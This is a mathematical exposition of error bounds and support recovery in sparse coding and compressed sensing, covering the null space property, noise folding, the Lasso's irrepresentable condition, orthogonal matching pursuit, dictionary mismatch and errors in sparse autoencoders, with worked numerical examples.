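The margin requires no extra assumption, because any dictionary with the plain property also has the stable one for some ρ < 1. But ρ may be close to 1, which makes the constant large. In the example with 101 atoms, the constant is 2.7 at k = 5, 18 at k = 40 and 110 at k = 45. So although ℓ1 minimisation recovers every 45-sparse code exactly on that dictionary, the theorem still allows an error a hundred times the size of the tail that causes it.

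Even when the data are noiseless, a tail can cause an error several times its own size. On the three-atom dictionary, take z = (−0.6, 0, 10), whose tail for k = 1 is the single coefficient −0.6. The data vector is (5.4, 8), which is also the vector for (0, 0.8, 9). ℓ1 minimisation returns this second code because its ℓ1 norm is 9.8, compared with 10.6 for z. The returned code loses the small coefficient and uses an atom that z does not. Its ℓ1 error is 2.4, four times the tail. Here ρ = 1/1.4, so the theorem's bound is twelve times the tail.

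Noise requires a condition on vectors outside the null space, because two codes that both fit noisy data differ by a v for which Dv is small but not zero. The *robust* form asks that every v whatsoever satisfy

‖v_S‖₁ ≤ ρ‖v outside S‖₁ + β‖Dv‖.

This adds to what noise-free recovery requires. Foucart and Rauhut observe that multiplying D by an invertible matrix leaves its null space unchanged, so noise-free recovery is unaffected. But such a matrix can shrink Dv almost to zero for some v outside the null space, and β then has to be very large.

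Their strongest version bounds the Euclidean length of v_S by (ρ/√k)‖v outside S‖₁ + β‖Dv‖, and it yields the two-term bound with A = 2(1 + ρ)²/(1 − ρ) and B = 2(3 + ρ)β/(1 − ρ). Apart from the requirement ρ < 1, the property is also necessary for such a bound. If the true code is any v and the noise is e = −Dv, the data vector is zero, so the decoder returns the zero code and the error is v. The two-term bound for this case has the same form as the robust property.

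Small restricted isometry constants imply this version, and so does low coherence. A lemma by Wang and colleagues amounts to the strongest form with

ρ = kμ/(1 − (k − 1)μ) and β = √(1 + (k − 1)μ)/(1 − (k − 1)μ),

and ρ < 1 holds exactly when (2k − 1)μ < 1. For μ = 0.05 and k = 5 this gives ρ = 0.31, A = 5.0 and B = 13. The direct proof for exactly sparse codes gave 5.6 in place of 13, so the general argument gives away a factor of more than two. For the penalised problem with λ = ε, Wang and colleagues' own theorem gives about 10.6 in place of 5.0 for the tail.

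### Coefficients that decay like a power

Suppose the coefficients, sorted by size, are 1, 2⁻ᵃ, 3⁻ᵃ and so on, with a > 1. Comparing the sum with an integral gives ‖t‖₁ ≤ k¹⁻ᵃ/(a − 1), so the tail term in the bound is at most

A·k^(1/2 − a)/(a − 1).

If A stays fixed, this shrinks as k grows. With a = 2, ten times as many active atoms reduce it by a factor of about 32. The Euclidean length of the tail is about k^(1/2 − a)/√(2a − 1), with the same exponent. Foucart and Rauhut conclude from this kind of comparison that measuring the tail by its sum loosens the estimate only slightly for compressible codes. The factor is √3 for a = 2, but already about 11 for a = 1.1.

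For a fixed dictionary, A grows with k and eventually goes to infinity. The table shows the result for a = 2 and μ = 0.05.

| k | ‖t‖₁/√k | A | Permitted error from the tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 | 2.7 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.081 | 5.0 | 0.41 |
| 8 | 0.042 | 13.6 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.030 | 80 | 2.4 |

The best choice is k = 5. The bound then permits an error of about 40% of the whole code's length, which is 1.04, although the tail beyond the fifth coefficient has length only 0.044. At k = 10 the bound is vacuous.

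When a < 1, the tail's sum also grows with the number of atoms. For a = 0.75, m = 10,000 and k = 25, ‖t‖₁/√k is about 6.2, while the tail has length 0.62 and the whole code has length 1.6. Even before multiplication by A, the bound is vacuous because it exceeds the length of the whole code.

### Many equal small coefficients

Now let the m − k remaining coefficients all have size τ. Their sum is (m − k)τ, so the tail term is

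A(m − k)τ/√k,

while the tail's Euclidean length is τ√(m − k). Leaving A aside, the first exceeds the second by a factor of √((m − k)/k). With m = 10,000, k = 100 and τ = 0.001, the tail has length 0.10 and ‖t‖₁/√k is 0.99. For the autoencoder with 4,096 atoms and k = 40 described earlier, a flat tail would also give a factor of 10.

The comparison reverses when the tail is concentrated in a few coefficients. If the tail is a single coefficient of 0.5 and k = 25, then ‖t‖₁/√k is 0.1, a fifth of ‖t‖₂. Cohen, Dahmen and DeVore (2009) discuss both cases in *Compressed Sensing and Best k-Term Approximation* and note that neither measure of the tail is always better.

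### Why the bound cannot use the tail's length

For flat tails, a bound with ‖t‖ on the right-hand side would be much better. Cohen and colleagues determine when such a bound is possible. They call a dictionary and decoder *instance optimal* of order k if, on noise-free data, the error for every code z is at most C₀ times the best k-term error of z, with both errors measured in the same norm. Whether instance optimality is possible depends heavily on that norm.

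When the recovery error and the tail are both measured by sums of absolute values, about k log(m/k) data dimensions are enough. Random matrices of that size have small restricted isometry constants with high probability, and these imply the null space property. ℓ1 minimisation is then instance optimal, with a constant of about 12 at best in the proof. Any decoder needs at least 2k dimensions to recover all exactly k-sparse codes, so covering every tail as well multiplies the required number of dimensions by at most a constant times log(m/k).

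When the error and the tail are both measured in Euclidean length, guaranteeing an error of at most C₀ times the tail requires the number of dimensions n to be at least m/C₀², even for k = 1. For C₀ = 3, n must be at least m/9.

The reason is that the dictionary's null space has dimension at least m − n. When m is much larger than n, this is close to the dimension m of the whole space of codes, so some single-atom code must lie close to the null space. Averaging over the atoms shows that for at least one atom d_j there is a code w that does not use d_j, has length at most √(n/(m − n)), and satisfies Dw = d_j. For n = 100 and m = 10,000, w has length at most about 0.1, yet it produces the same data as d_j with coefficient 1.

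No decoder can distinguish these two codes. The single-atom code has a best 1-term error of zero, so instance optimality with k = 1 requires the decoder to return that code. When the true code is w, the decoder's error is therefore slightly more than 1, while the best 1-term error of w is at most 0.1. So C₀ must be at least 10, which is √(m/n).

This example does not violate a bound stated in sums of absolute values, because w is spread thinly over thousands of atoms. For a random dictionary of this size, the absolute values of w add up to about 8, so the bound allows an error of order 1. The example does not violate the two-term bound either, which measures the error by its Euclidean norm and the tail by the sum of its absolute values. Cohen and colleagues show that about k log(m/k) dimensions suffice for this bound too. For norms with exponent p between 1 and 2, the number of dimensions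 needed rises gradually with p and is of order k(m/k)^(2 − 2/p) log(m/k).

### Guarantees for one code at a time

The code w was built to suit the dictionary. Such a match is very unlikely if the code is fixed before the dictionary is drawn at random. Cohen and colleagues prove that for suitably scaled Gaussian or random ±1 matrices, and for each fixed z, the Euclidean error is at most C₀‖t‖ with high probability. The constant C₀ can be any number above 3, and n only has to be of order k log(m/n).

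Their decoder tries every set of k atoms and keeps the least-squares fit closest to the data. Without noise, z_S and the chosen code both fit x to within ‖Dt‖, so the basic bound for two k-sparse codes gives

‖ẑ − z_S‖ ≤ 2‖Dt‖/σ_2k.

Adding the tail itself gives an error of at most ‖t‖ + 2‖Dt‖/σ_2k. For a random matrix and a tail fixed in advance, the probability that ‖Dt‖ exceeds ‖t‖ by more than a few percent falls exponentially in n. If σ_2k is also close to 1, the error bound is about 3‖t‖.

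The uniform guarantee requires one dictionary to work for all codes, including any chosen to exploit its null space. Here the code is fixed first, and the dictionary is then drawn at random. A variant of the theorem shows that, for any probability distribution over codes, a single dictionary works for all but a small fraction of them. Neither version covers a dictionary learned from the same data, because such a dictionary depends on the codes. Searching over all supports is also impractical, though Cohen and colleagues mention fast decoders with similar guarantees for certain specially constructed random matrices.

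### Noise folding

We can describe Dt more precisely in the common special case where every atom's coefficient carries small, independent random noise with standard deviation τ. Arias-Castro and Eldar (2011) show in *Noise Folding in Compressed Sensing* that, for most measurement matrices in common use, this noise is equivalent to ordinary noise on the data, except that the signal-to-noise ratio falls by a factor proportional to m/n. They call this effect *noise folding*.

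The factor comes from the covariance of the noise reaching the data, which is τ²DDᵀ. If the rows of D are orthogonal and have equal norm, that norm is √(m/n), because the m unit atoms have total squared length m, divided equally among n rows. The covariance is then τ²(m/n) times the identity, so each data coordinate receives white noise with standard deviation τ√(m/n). If the rows don't meet these conditions, *On the SNR Variability in Noisy Compressed Sensing* (2016) notes that the noise becomes coloured, meaning stronger in some directions than in others.

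On average, ‖Dt‖² equals the expected value of ‖t‖², but the noise from m coefficients is now concentrated in n dimensions, so each active atom picks up a share of the noise from all the inactive ones. *The Pros and Cons of Compressive Sensing for Wideband Signal Acquisition* (2011) finds that the signal-to-noise ratio halves, a loss of 3 decibels, every time m/n doubles, even if the decoder knows the support.

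The folded noise is spread over all directions, so the bounds for random noise apply to it. For example, if n = 1,000, m = 4,000, μ = 0.05 and k = 5, and all the small coefficients have size τ and random signs, the noise on the data has a standard deviation of about 2τ. The Dantzig selector's bound for this dictionary was 47 times the standard deviation, so the error in the large coefficients is at most about 94τ. Neglecting the small coefficients adds their length, 63τ, which brings the bound on the total error to about 157τ. For the same code, the two-term bound for ℓ1 minimisation is about 9,000τ.

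That gap depends on the signs being random. If each small coefficient instead has the sign of the inner product between its own atom and one fixed atom, the contributions along the fixed atom add up to roughly 100τ, compared with about 2τ for random signs. The tail then looks like an active coefficient that the true code does not contain.

Decaying coefficients cause a similar problem even when the input has no noise. The 2011 paper on wideband signals calls this "tail-folding" and describes it as worse than noise folding. As n falls relative to m, the decoder can recover fewer coefficients, so more of the code belongs to the tail and folds back onto the rest.

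## When does noise change which atoms are active?

An error bound can hold even when almost all the atoms in the decoded support are wrong. Suppose the true code has a single coefficient of 1, and the decoded code keeps it but adds a hundred coefficients of 0.001 on inactive atoms. The Euclidean distance between the two codes is only 0.01, but only one of the 101 atoms in the decoded support is correct. Donoho and colleagues point out that their stability results leave open whether the decoded support is correct, even though people who fit sparse models to noisy data routinely treat the terms in the fitted model as reliable.

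The basic bound of 2ε/σ_2k for k-sparse fits determines the support if the coefficients are large enough, because omitting an active atom causes an error in the code at least as large as that atom's coefficient. If z has exactly k active coefficients, all larger than 2ε/σ_2k in magnitude, any k-sparse code that fits must use those k atoms and no others. Faster decoders may return more than k atoms or fail to find a k-sparse fit, so they need separate conditions.

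### Orthonormal atoms and a threshold

When the atoms are orthonormal, the inner product of x with atom j is z_j plus the noise along that atom. Suppose this noise has magnitude at most τ for every atom. The inner product then has magnitude at most τ for an inactive atom, and more than τ for an active atom whose coefficient exceeds 2τ in magnitude. If every active coefficient is that large, keeping the atoms whose inner products exceed τ in magnitude recovers the support exactly.

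No method can do better under this assumption, because an inner product of exactly τ could come from a coefficient of 0 with noise τ or from a coefficient of 2τ with noise −τ.

For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, τ is again about σ√(2 log m), which is 4.1σ for m = 4,000. A coefficient therefore has to be above 8.1σ to be safe, and one of 4σ passes the threshold only about half the time.

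### Correlated atoms

A code ẑ solves the Lasso problem with penalty weight λ when each atom it uses has an inner product with the residual equal to λ times the sign of that atom's coefficient, and every other atom has an inner product with the residual of at most λ in absolute value.

Suppose there is no noise and ẑ has the right support S and the right signs s. The residual must then be λu, where

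u = D_S(D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹s

and D_S contains the active atoms. An inactive atom d_j stays out only if |d_jᵀu| ≤ 1. Since λ has cancelled, no choice of λ can repair a violation.

Let w_j be the weights in the least-squares fit of d_j by the active atoms. Then d_jᵀu is the sum of these weights, each multiplied by the sign of the corresponding active coefficient. If the sum exceeds 1 in absolute value, the active atoms represent d_j too well for the condition to hold. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, call the requirement that the absolute value stay below 1 the *irrepresentable condition*. Their strong version requires a fixed margin below 1, while the weak version requires only that the value be below 1. The condition is also often called Fuchs's condition, after J. J. Fuchs. *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity* (Wainwright, 2006)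 describes Fuchs's earlier work on the optimality conditions.

Zhao and Yu keep the atoms and coefficients fixed and let the number of measurements grow. For unit-length atoms, this amounts to making the coefficients ever larger relative to the noise. Under the strong condition, the Lasso finds the right support and signs with probability approaching 1. The weak condition is necessary for this, even if one chooses the best λ for each noisy data vector.

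The signs are unknown in advance, so one may want a condition that holds for all of them. In the worst case, every term in the sum is positive, so the condition is ‖w_j‖₁ < 1 for every inactive atom. Tropp (2004), in *Greed is Good*, calls this the *exact recovery condition* and shows that when it holds and there is no noise, both ℓ1 minimisation and orthogonal matching pursuit recover every code with support S. The margin, 1 minus the largest ‖w_j‖₁, is the *exact recovery coefficient*. If it is zero or negative and all k-sparse codes are unique, some combination of the atoms in S makes matching pursuit choose a wrong atom in its first step.

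The coherence condition (2k − 1)μ < 1 guarantees a positive margin, but the exact recovery condition can hold far outside that range. In one of Tropp's examples, atoms i and j have inner product β^|i − j|. For β = 0.2, the coherence condition guarantees a positive margin for at most two active atoms, while a bound that sums each atom's inner products with the others guarantees one for any number. Zhao and Yu prove that the irrepresentable condition holds in this example for any support when β < 1. At β = 0.75, an inactive atom between two active neighbours has weights that sum to 0.96.

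When the signal is noisy, keeping the coefficients of inactive atoms at zero requires λ times the exact recovery coefficient to be at least as large as the noise's correlation with those atoms. But a larger λ shrinks the active coefficients and can set weak ones to zero. *Constraints and Conditions* (2016) distinguishes the irrepresentable condition, which prevents false positives, from a minimum coefficient size, which prevents false negatives. For μ = 0.05, k = 5 and noise of length ε, the optimality conditions show that λ = 1.5ε gives the exact support if every active coefficient is at least 3ε in magnitude.

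### An inactive atom close to the sum of two active ones

Zhao and Yu's smallest example of failure has the geometry of these three atoms:

d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0, 1, 0), d₃ = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3).

The third atom is about 19 degrees from the direction of d₁ + d₂. Its weights on d₁ and d₂ are both 2/3, which add up to 4/3 if the active coefficients have the same sign and cancel if the signs are opposite.

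Take the code (2, 3, 0) without noise, so that x = (2, 3, 0). For any λ below 2/3, the Lasso's solution is

ẑ = (2 − 3λ, 3 − 3λ, 3λ).

The atom d₃ is inactive in the true code but has a positive coefficient in the decoded code, however small λ is. At λ = 0.001 the decoded code is only 0.005 from the true one, but it has three active atoms instead of two.

If the third entry of the noise is smaller than λ in absolute value, d₃ is still active whenever the other two atoms are. For symmetric noise of any size, the Lasso gets the support wrong at least half the time. By contrast, when the code is (−2, 3, 0) and λ < 2, the noise-free solution is (−2 + λ, 3 − λ, 0), which has the right support.

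d₃ becomes active because the penalty shrinks the coefficients of d₁ and d₂ towards zero. This leaves a residual along d₁ + d₂, which d₃ can reduce with a smaller sum of absolute coefficients than d₁ and d₂ would need. Zhao and Yu describe this as compensation for over-shrinkage.

The data here are enough to identify the right pair of atoms. The three atoms have σ₃ = 0.24, so the best fit with two atoms always uses that pair when the noise has norm below 0.23. Removing small coefficients after the Lasso also works, because any cut-off between 3λ and 2 − 3λ removes d₃ when λ < 1/3. More generally, *Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data* (2008) proves that the Lasso's code can converge to the true one even when the irrepresentable condition fails and the support stays wrong.

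### How often the condition holds

Zhao and Yu sampled random matrices of inner products to see how restrictive the condition is. Each matrix corresponds to a dictionary of m random unit vectors in m dimensions, so these dictionaries are not even overcomplete. The table gives the percentage of matrices that satisfied the strong condition.

| Atoms m | One eighth active | One quarter active |
|---|---|---|
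| 8 | 100 | 72.7 |
| 16 | 93.7 | 44.9 |
| 32 | 83.1 | 22.3 |
| 64 | 68.6 | 4.3 |
| 128 | 43.0 | below 1 |
| 256 | 19.5 | 0 |

Another simulation used 100 dictionaries of 32 atoms in 100 dimensions, with five active atoms and weak noise. For each dictionary, it drew the noise 1,000 times and checked whether any λ gave the right signs. The Lasso almost always succeeded when the largest sum of signed weights was below 0.8, and almost never when it was above 1.3. *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009) attributes the many false positives in Lasso models to how restrictive the condition becomes in high dimensions.

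### The smallest coefficient in matching pursuit

The minimum coefficient for orthogonal matching pursuit comes from comparing inner products in its first step. Let a be the size of the largest coefficient. The other k − 1 active atoms can reduce the inner product of x with that atom by at most (k − 1)μa, and the noise by at most ε. An inactive atom can receive at most kμa from the active atoms and ε from the noise. The algorithm therefore picks an active atom if

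a − (k − 1)μa − ε > kμa + ε, or a > 2ε/(1 − (2k − 1)μ).

After the first step, the residual is still a combination of the k true atoms plus the same noise e. The atoms not yet chosen keep their original coefficients, so the residual's largest coefficient is at least as large as the smallest original one. The same comparison therefore works at every step if the smallest original coefficient meets the condition. Least squares makes the residual orthogonal to the atoms already chosen, so the algorithm never chooses the same atom twice, and Donoho and colleagues show that it stops after exactly k steps.

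With μ = 0.05, the requirement grows from 3.6ε at k = 5 to 8ε at k = 8 and 40ε at k = 10. If the noise has an inner product of at most τ with each atom, τ replaces ε throughout the argument. For Gaussian noise with n = 1,000, m = 4,000 and k = 5, this substitution lowers the requirement from about 124σ to 15σ.

*Tight Recovery Guarantees for Orthogonal Matching Pursuit Under Gaussian Noise* (2019) derives a slightly sharper condition and shows that it is tight in the worst case. For many problem sizes, there is a dictionary and a code that fall just short of the condition and make the algorithm fail with high probability. *Relaxed Recovery Conditions for OMP/OLS by Exploiting both Coherence and Decay* (Herzet, Drémeau and Soussen, 2014) shows that unequal coefficients can make the task easier, with the coherence requirement relaxing from μ < 1/(2k − 1) towards μ < 1/k as the coefficients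 decay more strongly.

In the simulations by Donoho and colleagues, ℓ1 minimisation recovered the support almost perfectly, and matching pursuit did worse as the noise grew. They measured success by the share of the decoded code's energy on the true atoms, which small false coefficients barely change. The opening example would score 99.99% by that measure.

### Wainwright's threshold for random dictionaries

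Even without noise, the Lasso starts to select wrong atoms from a random dictionary when n falls below about 2k log(m − k). If the k active atoms are nearly orthogonal, the residual λu has length about λ√k, and its inner product with a random inactive atom has a standard deviation of about λ√(k/n). The largest of the m − k such inner products is about λ√(2k log(m − k)/n), which exceeds λ when n is below this threshold.

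Wainwright's theorem, which he published in its final form in 2009, makes this precise. Its simplest version assumes that the dictionary's entries are independent Gaussian variables, that the noise is Gaussian and independent of them, and that the support does not depend on the dictionary. The numbers k, n − k and m − k all go to infinity. The threshold is

n = 2k log(m − k) + k + 1.

If n exceeds this by a fixed percentage, the Lasso finds the support and all signs with probability approaching 1, as long as λ and the coefficients are large enough. If n falls short of it by a fixed percentage, that probability approaches 0 for any positive, non-increasing sequence of penalties, no matter how large the coefficients.

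Above the threshold, λ must be large enough to exclude atoms that happen to align with the noise, so it must exceed σ√(log(m − k)). The active coefficients must exceed λ to survive the shrinkage. For unit-length atoms, the smallest active coefficient must therefore be of order σ√(log m), multiplied by a factor that must grow under Wainwright's conditions, though it can do so arbitrarily slowly.

With n = 1,000 and m = 4,000, the formula allows 56 active atoms. The coherence of such a dictionary is typically about 0.17, so the condition (2k − 1)μ < 1 allows only three. But the coherence guarantee holds for every support at once, while Wainwright's theorem applies to one support chosen independently of the dictionary.

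Noise reduces the number of atoms the Lasso can identify. When n is proportional to m, noise-free ℓ1 minimisation can recover codes in which a fixed fraction of the atoms are active. Wainwright shows that with noise, this fraction has to shrink like 1/log m.

He tested the threshold for 128, 256 and 512 atoms, with 200 trials per setting. The success rate rose rapidly near the predicted point, and more sharply for larger problems, but the transition is still gradual at these sizes. For 32 active atoms out of 256, the formula gives a threshold of 379 dimensions, yet 19.5% of Zhao and Yu's dictionaries passed with only 256.

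The theorem is much less precise if the atoms are correlated, because success and failure then have separate thresholds. It assumes that the underlying covariance matrix satisfies the exact recovery condition with a margin γ and that its eigenvalues lie within given bounds. For γ = 0.5 and eigenvalues between 0.5 and 2, it guarantees success above about 16 × 2k log(m − k) and failure below about 0.008 × 2k log(m − k), and makes no prediction in between.

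### Why weak atoms go first

All the minimum-coefficient conditions set a single lower bound on the magnitudes of the active coefficients, and strong coefficients easily exceed it. A weak atom can drop out of the code because shrinkage or noise takes its coefficient below the threshold, or because a similar atom replaces it.

Suppose a single atom with coefficient a remains to be found, and a competitor has inner product c ≥ 0 with it. The competitor has the larger inner product with the data if the noise favours it by more than a(1 − c). Noise of length ε can do this whenever

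a < ε√(2/(1 − c)).

For c = 0, 0.9 and 0.99, the limits are 1.4ε, 4.5ε and 14ε. If ε = 0.1 and c = 0.99, the limit is 1.4, so an atom with coefficient 10 is safe but one with coefficient 0.5 is not. If a code contains both, swapping the weak atom changes it by about 0.7, or 7% of its length.

With Gaussian noise and c = 0.9, the swap happens about 25% of the time for a coefficient of 3σ and about 1% of the time for 10σ. Tropp notes that the best approximation with a fixed number of atoms is a discontinuous function of the data, so the change is abrupt.

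### Keeping the k largest coefficients

Some sparse autoencoders always keep the k largest outputs of their encoder. If the true code has exactly k active atoms, this rule selects one false atom for every weak atom it misses. If fewer than k are active, it also selects atoms whose outputs come from noise or overlap between atoms. If more than k are active, it discards the weakest even when there is no noise.

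Strong atoms make this worse if the encoder ranks atoms in a single step. Suppose it ranks them by their inner products with x. The comparison used for matching pursuit then guarantees the right support only if

smallest coefficient > (2k − 1)μ × largest coefficient + 2τ.

For μ = 0.05 and k = 5, an active atom with less than 45% of the largest coefficient is not guaranteed to be selected, even without noise. In the three-atom example with code (2, 3, 0), the inner products are 2, 3 and 3.33, so keeping the two largest replaces d₁ with d₃. Matching pursuit avoids the dependence on the largest coefficient because it subtracts the strong atoms before looking for the weak ones. A trained encoder need not use the atoms as its weights, so it may do better or worse than keeping the largest inner products.

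Compressible codes have no clear boundary between active and inactive atoms. With orthonormal atoms, the k atoms with the largest coefficients are guaranteed to stay the same only if the gap between coefficients k and k + 1 exceeds 2τ. For coefficients 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the fifth is 0.040 and the sixth is 0.028, so noise of 0.0062 per coefficient, about 15% of the fifth, can swap them. As k grows, the gap in this sequence shrinks to about 2/k of the k-th coefficient. Such a swap changes which atoms are counted as active but hardly affects the reconstruction error, because the two coefficients are almost equal.

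## What happens when the dictionary used for decoding is slightly wrong?

The bounds so far assume that the decoder uses exactly the dictionary that generated the data. Often one has only an estimate D̂, learned from data or based on a simplified physical model. The term (D − D̂)z then acts as additional noise that grows with the coefficients, as in the earlier example with coefficients 3 and 4. If each atom of D̂ lies within α of its partner in D, once order and signs match, then

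‖(D − D̂)z‖ ≤ Σ|z_j|‖d_j − d̂_j‖ ≤ α‖z‖₁.

Every earlier guarantee therefore applies with D̂ in place of D and a noise level of ε + α‖z‖₁, which is also the step behind Garfinkle and Hillar's bound for recovered codes. For a k-sparse code ẑ that fits x to within ε, the basic bound becomes

‖ẑ − z‖ ≤ (2ε + α‖z‖₁)/σ_2k,

where σ_2k now belongs to D̂.

The decoder also needs a larger tolerance, because the true code z can have a misfit as large as ε + α‖z‖₁ under D̂, and ℓ1 minimisation with tolerance ε may exclude it. The right tolerance therefore depends on the unknown code.

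### Forty atoms, each off by 0.1

In an example with no noise, 40 active coefficients equal to 1, and nearly orthogonal atoms, the code and the data vector both have length about √40 ≈ 6.3. Every atom is off by 0.1, an angle of about 6 degrees.

If all 40 errors, each of length 0.1, point the same way, they add up to a vector of length 4, which is 63% of the signal's length. If they point in random directions, their squared lengths add, and the total error is approximately 0.1 × √40 ≈ 0.63, or 10% of the signal's length. For k equal coefficients and an error of length α in each atom, the relative error is α√k in the worst case and about α in the random case, so only the worst-case relative error grows with the number of active atoms.

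Errors in the learned atoms point in the same direction if, for example, every atom includes a small component along one direction that all the data share. If the coefficients had random signs, most of the summed error would still cancel. Many sparse autoencoders produce only nonnegative coefficients, so their aligned errors add without canceling.

Atom errors can also make the dictionary worse conditioned. Since ‖v‖₁ ≤ √(2k)‖v‖ for a 2k-sparse v, σ_2k can fall by as much as α√(2k), which is 0.89 here. Even if the true dictionary has σ_2k = 1, the dictionary used for decoding is only guaranteed to have σ_2k of at least 0.11, and the bound on the code error is about 38, six times the code's norm. With random errors in 768 dimensions, the smallest singular value of a typical set of 80 atoms falls by at most about 0.13, and the error bound is about 0.73.

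A small error in a strong atom can also make an inactive atom appear active. Let d₁ and d₂ be orthogonal unit vectors, and let the learned version of d₁ point along d₁ − 0.1d₂. The data vector 10d₁ then equals 10.05 times the learned atom plus 1 times d₂, although d₂ is inactive. For 100d₁, the false coefficient is 10. Because this coefficient grows with the signal, no fixed threshold always removes it, and it can exceed the true coefficient of a weak atom.

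Inspecting D̂ alone may not reveal any of this. If D̂ is a rotated copy of D, its atoms point in the wrong directions, but the inner products between them are the same as in D, and so are μ, δ_k and σ_s.

### Perturbed dictionaries in ℓ1 minimisation

Herman and Strohmer (2009), in *General Deviants*, extended Candès's stability theorem to this case. They measure the perturbation by its effect on sparse codes. Let ν_s be the most that D̂ − D can stretch an s-sparse vector, divided by the most that D can. The restricted isometry constant of D̂ is then at most

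(1 + δ_s)(1 + ν_s)² − 1.

Candès's proof needs this value to be below √2 − 1 for s = 2k. For an exactly k-sparse code without noise, they obtain

‖ẑ − z‖ ≤ Cκν_k‖Dz‖, with κ = √((1 + δ_k)/(1 − δ_k)).

The constant C is Candès's noise constant adjusted for the perturbation. In the paper's example with δ_2k = 0.1 and a perturbation of 5%, the restricted isometry constant can rise to 0.213, which raises C from 5.5 to 9.1. If the 0.1 and 5% figures also hold for k atoms, the theorem's error bound is half the data vector's length.

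Even when δ_2k = 0, the condition fails once ν_2k reaches 19%. If the errors are aligned and k = 40, each atom must therefore be accurate to about 0.02, or roughly 1.2 degrees. For compressible codes, the theorem also requires the tail to be small relative to the k largest coefficients. A code with 10,000 atoms, k = 25 and sorted coefficients that decay like j^(−0.75) misses this requirement by a factor of more than four.

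Their simulations gave much smaller errors. They drew Gaussian dictionaries of 512 atoms in 128 dimensions, added Gaussian perturbations, and decoded noise-free data with the perturbed dictionary. With ten active atoms, perturbations of 1%, 5% and 10% led to average code errors of 0.97%, 4.9% and 9.7%. The code error was therefore about equal to the perturbation, as in the random case above. No theorem guaranteed this accuracy, because a typical set of 20 atoms from such a dictionary already has a restricted isometry constant of about 0.8.

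Herman and Strohmer also bound the error of least squares when the true support is known. This bound is also proportional to κν_k‖Dz‖, with a factor of only 1/√(1 − δ_k). Much of the error caused by a wrong dictionary would therefore remain even if the decoder found every active atom.

### Basis mismatch

In radar and spectral analysis, the dictionary often consists of sinusoids on a grid of frequencies, but the frequencies in the data can fall between grid points. Chi, Scharf, Pezeshki and Calderbank (2011) studied the effects of this mismatch in *Sensitivity to Basis Mismatch in Compressed Sensing*. *Reconciling Compressive Sampling Systems for Spectrally-sparse Continuous-time Signals* (2011) explains that a mismatch increases the number of nonzero coefficients, which may then exceed what the decoder can recover.

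A sinusoid can lose its sparse code when its frequency falls between those in the dictionary. For signals of 1,000 samples, the 1,000 complex sinusoids on the standard frequency grid, scaled to length one, form an orthonormal basis. A sinusoid on the grid has a 1-sparse code, but a unit-length sinusoid halfway between two grid frequencies has 1,000 nonzero coefficients. The two largest each have magnitude 0.64, and the others shrink roughly in inverse proportion to their distance from the true frequency. Capturing 99% of the signal's squared length takes about 40 coefficients.

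A smaller offset, a tenth of the grid spacing, leaves a main coefficient of 0.98. The other 999 coefficients have a combined Euclidean length of 0.18, but their absolute values sum to 1.4. If they are treated as a tail, the two-term bound for ℓ1 minimisation with k = 1 permits an error larger than the whole code. Keeping the 1-sparse code and counting the atom error as noise is much better, since that noise has length 0.18.

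Suppose the true and assumed dictionaries are any two orthonormal bases, and each true atom has a coefficient of magnitude at most β on every assumed atom except its match. Each coefficient outside the true support is then at most β‖z‖₁ in size, so the sizes of all m − k of them sum to at most (m − k)β‖z‖₁. For the offset of a tenth, β is 0.11 and this bound is 109, while the actual sum is 1.4. The bound is loose because it treats every coefficient as if it were as large as the largest, and for sinusoids most are much smaller.

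### Correcting the dictionary while decoding

The simplest remedy is a finer grid, which *Reducing Basis Mismatch in Harmonic Signal Recovery via Alternating Convex Search* (2014) describes along with more elaborate remedies. A grid five times finer reduces the largest possible atom error from 0.85 to 0.18. But neighbouring atoms are orthogonal on the original grid and have an inner product of 0.94 on the finer one. With coherence μ that high, the condition (2k − 1)μ < 1 holds only for a single active atom (k = 1).

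Another approach estimates how far each active atom is from its true frequency. To first order, shifting the frequency adds a multiple of the atom's derivative with respect to frequency, so one can append these derivatives to the dictionary and solve for their coefficients during decoding. For an offset of a tenth of the grid spacing, this reduces the atom error from 0.18 to about 0.02. If the enlarged dictionary is still well conditioned, most of the α‖z‖₁ term disappears.

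The offsets are hard to find without such an approximation. *Signal Recovery in Perturbed Fourier Compressed Sensing* (2017) points out that one cannot search for each offset separately when there are fewer measurements than atoms. Block coordinate descent, which adjusts some unknowns while holding the others fixed, is then necessary, and the accuracy depends on how far apart the active frequencies are. Tang and colleagues avoid the grid by using atomic norm minimisation, which estimates continuous frequencies and amplitudes through a convex program.

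All these methods rely on knowing how the atoms can change. *Sparsity-Cognizant Total Least-Squares for Perturbed Compressive Sampling* (Zhu, Leus and Giannakis, 2011) considers perturbed dictionaries more generally. If the correction is unrestricted, we cannot tell from a single data vector which correction is right. When a nonzero code ẑ leaves a residual r, adding rẑᵀ/‖ẑ‖² to the dictionary makes the fit perfect, whether r came from wrong atoms or from noise. Identifying the correction requires known structure or many data vectors that share the same dictionary.

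### Dictionary error and encoder error in sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder can fail because its decoder columns are wrong or because its encoder finds poor codes for them. Let r(x) be the encoder's output and ẑ the code one gets by solving a sparse coding problem for x with the same decoder. Then

‖r(x) − z‖ ≤ ‖r(x) − ẑ‖ + ‖ẑ − z‖.

The first distance, often called the *amortisation gap*, is the encoder's share. The second remains even with careful decoding and includes the dictionary error.

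Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, used synthetic data to tell the two apart. Their codes have k coefficients drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and a random matrix maps them to fewer dimensions. The test data contain combinations of active atoms that the training data lack. They trained several types of autoencoder, then decoded the same test vectors with the trained encoder, with FISTA (an iterative algorithm for the Lasso) on the frozen decoder, and with FISTA starting from the encoder's output. For comparison, they also ran FISTA with the true dictionary and DL-FISTA, which learns its own dictionary by alternating between codes and atoms.

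Barin-Pacela and colleagues scored each method by the average correlation between true and decoded coefficients, after matching atoms. With the true dictionary, FISTA reached at least 0.95 on familiar combinations at every size from 50 to 10,000 atoms, so the sparse coding problem was solvable. The three methods that used the autoencoder's dictionary mostly scored between 0.15 and 0.4. DL-FISTA scored between 0.75 and 0.95 on the smaller problems but fell to about 0.3 at 10,000 atoms. They conclude that the learned dictionary is the main limit.

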